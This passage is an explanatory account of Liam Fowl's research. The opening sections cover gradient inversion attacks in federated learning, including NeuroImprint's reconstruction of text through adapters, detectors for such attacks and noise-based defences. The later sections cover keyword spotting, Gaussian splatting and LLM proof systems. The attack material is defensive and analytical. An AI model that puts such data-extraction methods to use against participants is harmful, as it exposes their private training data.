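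Carletti, Foggia and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest test in *On the Detectability of Active Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*. They gave devices three checks that look for improbable patterns in the weights and sudden changes in the loss or the gradients. The checks caught every simulated attack in the main tests. In one setting with ten users, the checks also raised false alarms in 34% of ordinary rounds, but looser thresholds reduced this to 4% with almost no loss of detection. The team tested four newer attacks and none of Fowl's own, though one uses the same bins as *Robbing the Fed*.

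Fowl and his co-authors had expected this defence and doubted it would work. They argued that an attacker could disguise the altered weights with a little noise, and that inspectors would always lag behind the latest attack. Later work partly supports them. Garov and colleagues built an attack that passed their own checks, and Wang and Li, then Carletti and colleagues, did not propose checks aimed at it until 2025. Even so, the bins and cut-offs in Fowl's papers now look easy for a device to find if it checks. Both 2025 teams ran their detectors in the laboratory, so it is unclear how many phones or hospitals run such checks.

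Attacks now also target newer ways of training. *TriShield* (2026), a paper proposing a defence, describes NeuroImprint, an attack on adapters, which are small add-on modules that users train instead of the whole language model. The server prepares units so that each one responds to a single training example, then divides the weight gradient by the bias gradient, as in *Robbing the Fed*. The attack reconstructs 59% to 79% of the text on models including Llama 3.2. *TriShield* calls it "virtually undetectable by standard monitoring" because the model stays just as useful. Checks like those of Carletti and colleagues might still catch it, because they also examine weights and gradients.

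### Attacks that leave the model unaltered

Inspecting the model does not protect against an honest-but-curious server, which leaves the model unchanged, and attacks by such servers have improved since Fowl's papers. *Reconstructing Training Data from Adapter-based Federated Large Language Models* (2026) credits DAGER, an attack on language models, with the first exact recovery of entire batches of text from gradients. Text consists of tokens from a known list, so an attacker using DAGER can test which ones fit the gradient. *Decepticons* presented honest-but-curious attacks on text as weak, but that comparison is now out of date.

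The attacker may be another participant rather than the server. *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning* (2026) describes how one participant who follows the rules can reconstruct other participants' text from the combined updates. A trustworthy server is therefore not enough to protect the data of hospitals or banks that train a model together.

*Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints* (2026) notes that malicious servers can still extract more than honest ones, but it studies honest servers because users who inspect the model may notice that it has been altered. Fowl's attacks are therefore best read as showing how much a server can extract when nobody inspects the model.

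### Differential privacy and its cost

Fowl's papers recommend local differential privacy as the defence, in which each device limits the size of its gradients and adds noise before sending them. Replacing a user's data with any other data can then change the probability of any given message by at most a factor of e^ε. A smaller ε gives more privacy but requires more noise. The guarantee does not depend on what the server does with the model, so it covers both kinds of server and attacks that nobody has invented yet.

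Adding a little noise to the gradients is not enough to hide private data. Suppose noise changes the bias gradient in the earlier example from 0.3 to 0.2. The division then gives (3, 7.5) instead of (2, 5), but the two numbers keep the same ratio. In a photograph, this error changes the contrast but leaves the content recognisable. Noise on the weight gradients also blurs the picture, but in *Robbing the Fed*, private pictures remained visible with a noise level of 0.01.

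Enough noise will defeat any of these attacks, but it also lowers the model's accuracy, as it did in the poisoning experiments. *Decepticons* cites a study that found that underrepresented groups lose the most accuracy. Those groups may also supply the unusual pictures that the attack by Wen and colleagues isolates first, so the people who benefit most from the noise may also lose the most accuracy.

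## What has he worked on since his doctorate?

Fowl had joined Google by November 2022, and his papers from there are about speech recognition and building three-dimensional scenes from photographs. In 2026 a "Liam H Fowl", almost certainly the same person, published two papers from Princeton on getting AI models to prove mathematical theorems. None of these papers is about security, but he kept co-writing security papers with his old group until 2024.

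### Google and Princeton

Fowl's time at Google is known from two papers, which give his affiliation as "Google LLC, USA" in November 2022 and "Google, New York" in January 2025. His CV ends with his doctorate in May 2022 and lists no job at Google, though he updated it after NeurIPS 2022 accepted *Sleeper Agent*. He therefore probably started at Google in the second half of that year. No known public source gives his job title, team, or start and end dates. The University of Maryland page for Goldstein's group lists a later employer for many former members, but not for Fowl.

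His security papers from this period may include work he began earlier. The two studies of text in federated learning appeared at the ICLR conference in 2023, and the study of poisons made with diffusion models followed in 2024.

The move to Princeton is an inference from the name. ML Anthology lists nine papers under *Fowl, Liam H*, several of them written with the Maryland group from 2022 to 2024. The Princeton papers use the same first name, middle initial and surname, and are also about machine learning. A coincidence is therefore unlikely, but no known staff page, profile or announcement confirms the move.

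If he is the same person, he moved after January 2025. He may have kept some role at Google, but the later of the two Princeton papers suggests he had left. It lists only a Princeton affiliation for Fowl, although it lists Amazon as another author's employer and notes that the research is separate from that author's work there.

That affiliation is Princeton Language and Intelligence (PLI), which Princeton University describes as an interdisciplinary team that studies how AI works, its use in academic fields and its safety. Its director, the computer scientist Sanjeev Arora, is a co-author of both papers.

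### Detecting a wake phrase

Fowl was one of five Google employees on *Exploring Sequence-to-Sequence Transformer-Transducer Models for Keyword Spotting* (2022), in which Labrador, Zhao and colleagues adapted a speech recogniser to detect phrases such as "Okay Google". A phone or smart speaker has to detect such a phrase before it can respond to anything else. Labrador worked on the paper as an intern.

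The team edited the transcripts used for training, replacing each wake phrase with one special symbol. The recogniser, which otherwise writes out letters, learned to treat the whole phrase as a single sound. This avoids a problem with transcribing everything and searching the text, where a single wrong letter, as in "Okay GOOGL", can make the search miss the phrase. The highest probability the recogniser gives the symbol at any moment in a recording serves as a confidence score. Engineers can choose a threshold for that score depending on whether they mind false alarms or missed phrases more.

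A second round of training penalised mistakes about the symbol directly. The recogniser produces its four most likely transcripts of a recording, and any transcript with a missing or extra symbol adds to the loss in proportion to its probability. If the speaker says "Okay Google" once and a transcript with probability 0.3 lacks the symbol, that transcript adds about 0.3 to the loss, so training makes it less likely.

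Labrador and colleagues trained the systems on 7.6 million recordings, about half of them containing a wake phrase. They compared them by equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where false alarms and missed phrases are equally common:

| System | Small version | Large version |
|---|---|---|
| Transcribe and search | 8.24% | 3.55% |
| Special symbol | 5.68% | 3.37% |
| Special symbol with second round of training | 5.24% | 3.27% |
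| Conventional detector | 3.78% | 3.38% |

The symbol worked clearly better than searching a transcript, even when the search tolerated misspellings. It did not beat the conventional detector at the small size, about 350,000 parameters, which matters most for devices with little computing power. At the large size it did slightly better, but it used 13 million parameters, compared with 3.9 million for the conventional detector. Adding the scores of the two large systems worked best. At a 1% false alarm rate, the combination missed 3.75% of wake phrases, compared with 4.34% for the conventional detector alone.

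The paper touches on Fowl's earlier subject only once. The new method does not need labels marking the exact moment of each sound, and Labrador and colleagues note that this could simplify training such detectors with federated learning.

### Surfaces from photographs

Fowl wrote his other Google paper with two Maryland researchers, the mathematician Meenakshi Krishnan and the computer scientist Ramani Duraiswami. In *3D Gaussian Splatting with Normal Information for Mesh Extraction and Improved Rendering* (Krishnan, Fowl and Duraiswami, 2025), they set out to improve a popular way of turning photographs of a place into a scene that a computer can show from new angles.

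Gaussian splatting represents the scene as a cloud of soft coloured blobs, often several million, each with its own position, shape and opacity. A computer adjusts the blobs until they reproduce the photographs, but nothing in this process makes them lie on real surfaces. Animators and game designers often need a mesh, a surface built from small flat pieces, and a mesh extracted from ordinary splatting tends to be noisy and full of holes.

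Krishnan and colleagues added a training term that checks the geometry. They use the blobs to estimate a signed distance function, which gives the distance from any point to the nearest surface and is zero on the surface. Its gradient there points straight out of the surface, in a direction called the normal. A ready-made neural network separately estimates the normals from each photograph. The new term compares the two estimates by cosine similarity, which *Witches' Brew* used to compare gradients. The published formula adds this similarity to a loss that training minimises, which would push the directions apart, so it presumably contains a sign error.

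The new method scored slightly higher than SuGaR, the closest earlier method that also produces meshes. On indoor scenes from a standard collection, it scored 29.87 decibels for similarity to real photographs, against 29.43 for SuGaR and 30.41 for ordinary splatting. On two scenes of a truck and a train, it scored 21.83, against 21.58 for SuGaR and 23.14 for ordinary splatting. Producing a usable mesh therefore still reduced realism somewhat in these tests, though in a third collection the new method beat ordinary splatting by a fraction of a decibel. The published pictures show cleaner meshes than those from ordinary splatting, but Krishnan and colleagues did not measure how accurate the meshes are.

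### When a solver and its grader share a mistake

The first Princeton paper, *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (February 2026), is about proofs in ordinary mathematical prose for problems like those of the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading competition for school pupils. Fowl shares equal credit for it with Xingyu Dang and Rohit Agarwal, a doctoral student who lists it as submitted to NeurIPS 2026.

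A common approach uses one language model as both solver and grader. The solver writes a proof, the grader looks for errors, and the solver tries to fix them. Because both roles miss the same errors, repeated revision can settle on a wrong proof that both treat as basically correct, and further revision does not help. The team calls this a cognitive well.

In an earlier system, they found that the grader had accepted an answer five times in a row even though the solver had included a note that it could not prove the last step. The team ran that grader another 20 times on the same text, and it accepted the answer six times. When they deleted the note, the grader never accepted it. They think the note led the grader to check only the smaller results claimed in the answer, and not whether the problem had been solved.

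Their own system starts in the usual way, with several solvers working in parallel and a grader instructed to be strict. If it gets stuck, it does the following:

1. It picks out up to three unproved claims on which the attempted proofs depend most.
2. It writes down each claim and its negation, and gives both to new solver and grader runs that do not see the earlier attempts.
3. If only one of the pair gets a convincing proof, that statement joins a pool of established facts for the next attempt. If both do, or neither does, the system marks the claim as unresolved.

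Testing a statement's negation guards against a persuasive proof of something false. Starting fresh keeps the faulty argument from influencing the verdict. In one geometry problem, the system guessed that three points lay on a single line and proved it separately. This showed that several lines were the same, which made the rest of the problem much easier.

The best evidence for the method is a test that removed the claim-checking step. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the model, the full system scored 55% on the 30 problems of IMO-ProofBench Advanced. Without that step it scored 34.3%, even though the team let it use as much computation on every problem as the full system had used on its hardest one.

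The evidence that the fresh start matters is weaker. Of 73 claims, the system settled 30 in isolation and 25 when it could also see the earlier attempts. The team stresses that 20 of the 30 successes failed once the earlier attempts were visible. But the totals imply that 15 of the 43 failures then succeeded, so the system settled about a third of each group. Much of the change was probably chance. The longer prompts may also have hurt performance simply because they were longer, which the team acknowledges it did not test.

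The strict grader is useful for a different reason, which is that it wrongly passed 17.2% of flawed proofs, compared with 31.7% for the benchmark's own automatic grader. It also rejected 26.1% of good proofs, compared with 6.2%, but in this system a wrongly rejected proof only leads to another round of work, while a wrongly accepted one may become the final answer. A grader can therefore work better in a solver even if it agrees with human markers less often.

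With Gemini 3.0 Pro, the system scored 67.1% on IMO-ProofBench Advanced at about $31 a question. The method also raised the scores of models from other companies. Under automatic grading, Claude 4.6 Opus rose from 23.8% for a single attempt to 85.7%, and DeepSeek-V3.2 from 15.2% to 66.7%. These scores are imprecise because there are only 30 problems. Over ten runs with the cheaper Gemini 3.0 Flash, the average score had a 95% confidence interval of 49.1% to 56.1%.

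For comparison, the team estimated that an earlier system using repeated checking cost about $372 a question in practice, and that another could cost more than $3,000.

### Proofs that a computer can check

A language model used as a grader can make mistakes. *Goedel-Architect* (Chung, Cai and colleagues, June 2026), the second Princeton paper, avoids this by having the model write proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. Errors can then come only from translating the problem into Lean incorrectly. Fowl is one of three equal main contributors and joint last author with Arora. In this field, the last authors are usually the people who led the project.

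The system first writes a blueprint, a plan of definitions and lemmas (smaller results) leading up to the theorem. Each lemma has an exact statement in Lean and a list of the other lemmas its proof may use, but no proof yet. The model then tries to prove all the lemmas in parallel. For each one, it receives only the results on that lemma's list, but it can also use the Lean checker and search a large library of known mathematics.

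When a proof fails, the model can sometimes prove that the lemma is false. Otherwise it must write a short report on whether the lemma seems false or just too hard, and how to repair it or break it into easier pieces. The system uses these reports to rewrite the whole blueprint, keeps the lemmas it has already proved, and tries again, up to 16 times on the harder problems.

One example comes from the 1971 Putnam, a competition for North American undergraduates. A lemma in the blueprint stated that every whole-number function that never decreases and satisfies f(mn) = f(m)f(n) has the form f(n) = nᵏ. The model disproved this with the function that is always zero, which does not have that form because nᵏ equals 1 when n is 1. The next version of the blueprint added the condition f(1) = 1. Such disproofs occurred in 292 of the 672 problems in PutnamBench, a collection of past Putnam problems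 translated into Lean.

The system ran on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a cheap model that anyone can download. It solved 200 of the PutnamBench problems with its first blueprints and 508, or 75.6%, after 16 rounds of revision, for $294 in total. A year earlier, *Goedel-Prover-V2* (Lin and colleagues, 2025), a project with several of the same authors, had solved 86.

Chung and colleagues put the cost of a single run of Hilbert, the next best system with public code, at about $163,000, and its best score at 70.0%. Much of the difference in cost comes from the price of the model, since Hilbert used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Goedel-Architect's design also helps. On 200 of the problems, it had solved 76.0% by its eighth revision, while the same DeepSeek model with the same tools but no blueprint solved 54.5% in up to 32 attempts per problem.

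The score rose further when the system started from ordinary-language proofs drafted by DeepSeek models. With up to four attempts per problem, it solved 597 problems, or 88.8%, for $985.67. Chung and colleagues also studied nine problems from several competitions that the system had failed to solve in 4 to 12 runs each. It solved all nine when given an ordinary-language proof by the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro. They conclude that the hard part of such problems is finding the overall plan, though in this test Gemini had supplied the plan.

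These results were the best for a fully open system in June 2026, but some closed systems already exceeded 99% on PutnamBench. By December, AI models had moved beyond competition problems to settling famous open questions in mathematics.

Most of the PutnamBench problems are also old enough that their solutions could have been in a model's training data. The 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad is a cleaner test, because it took place after the training data for every model in the system had been collected. Goedel-Architect solved three of its six problems, starting each time from an ordinary-language proof written by Gemini 3.1 Pro.
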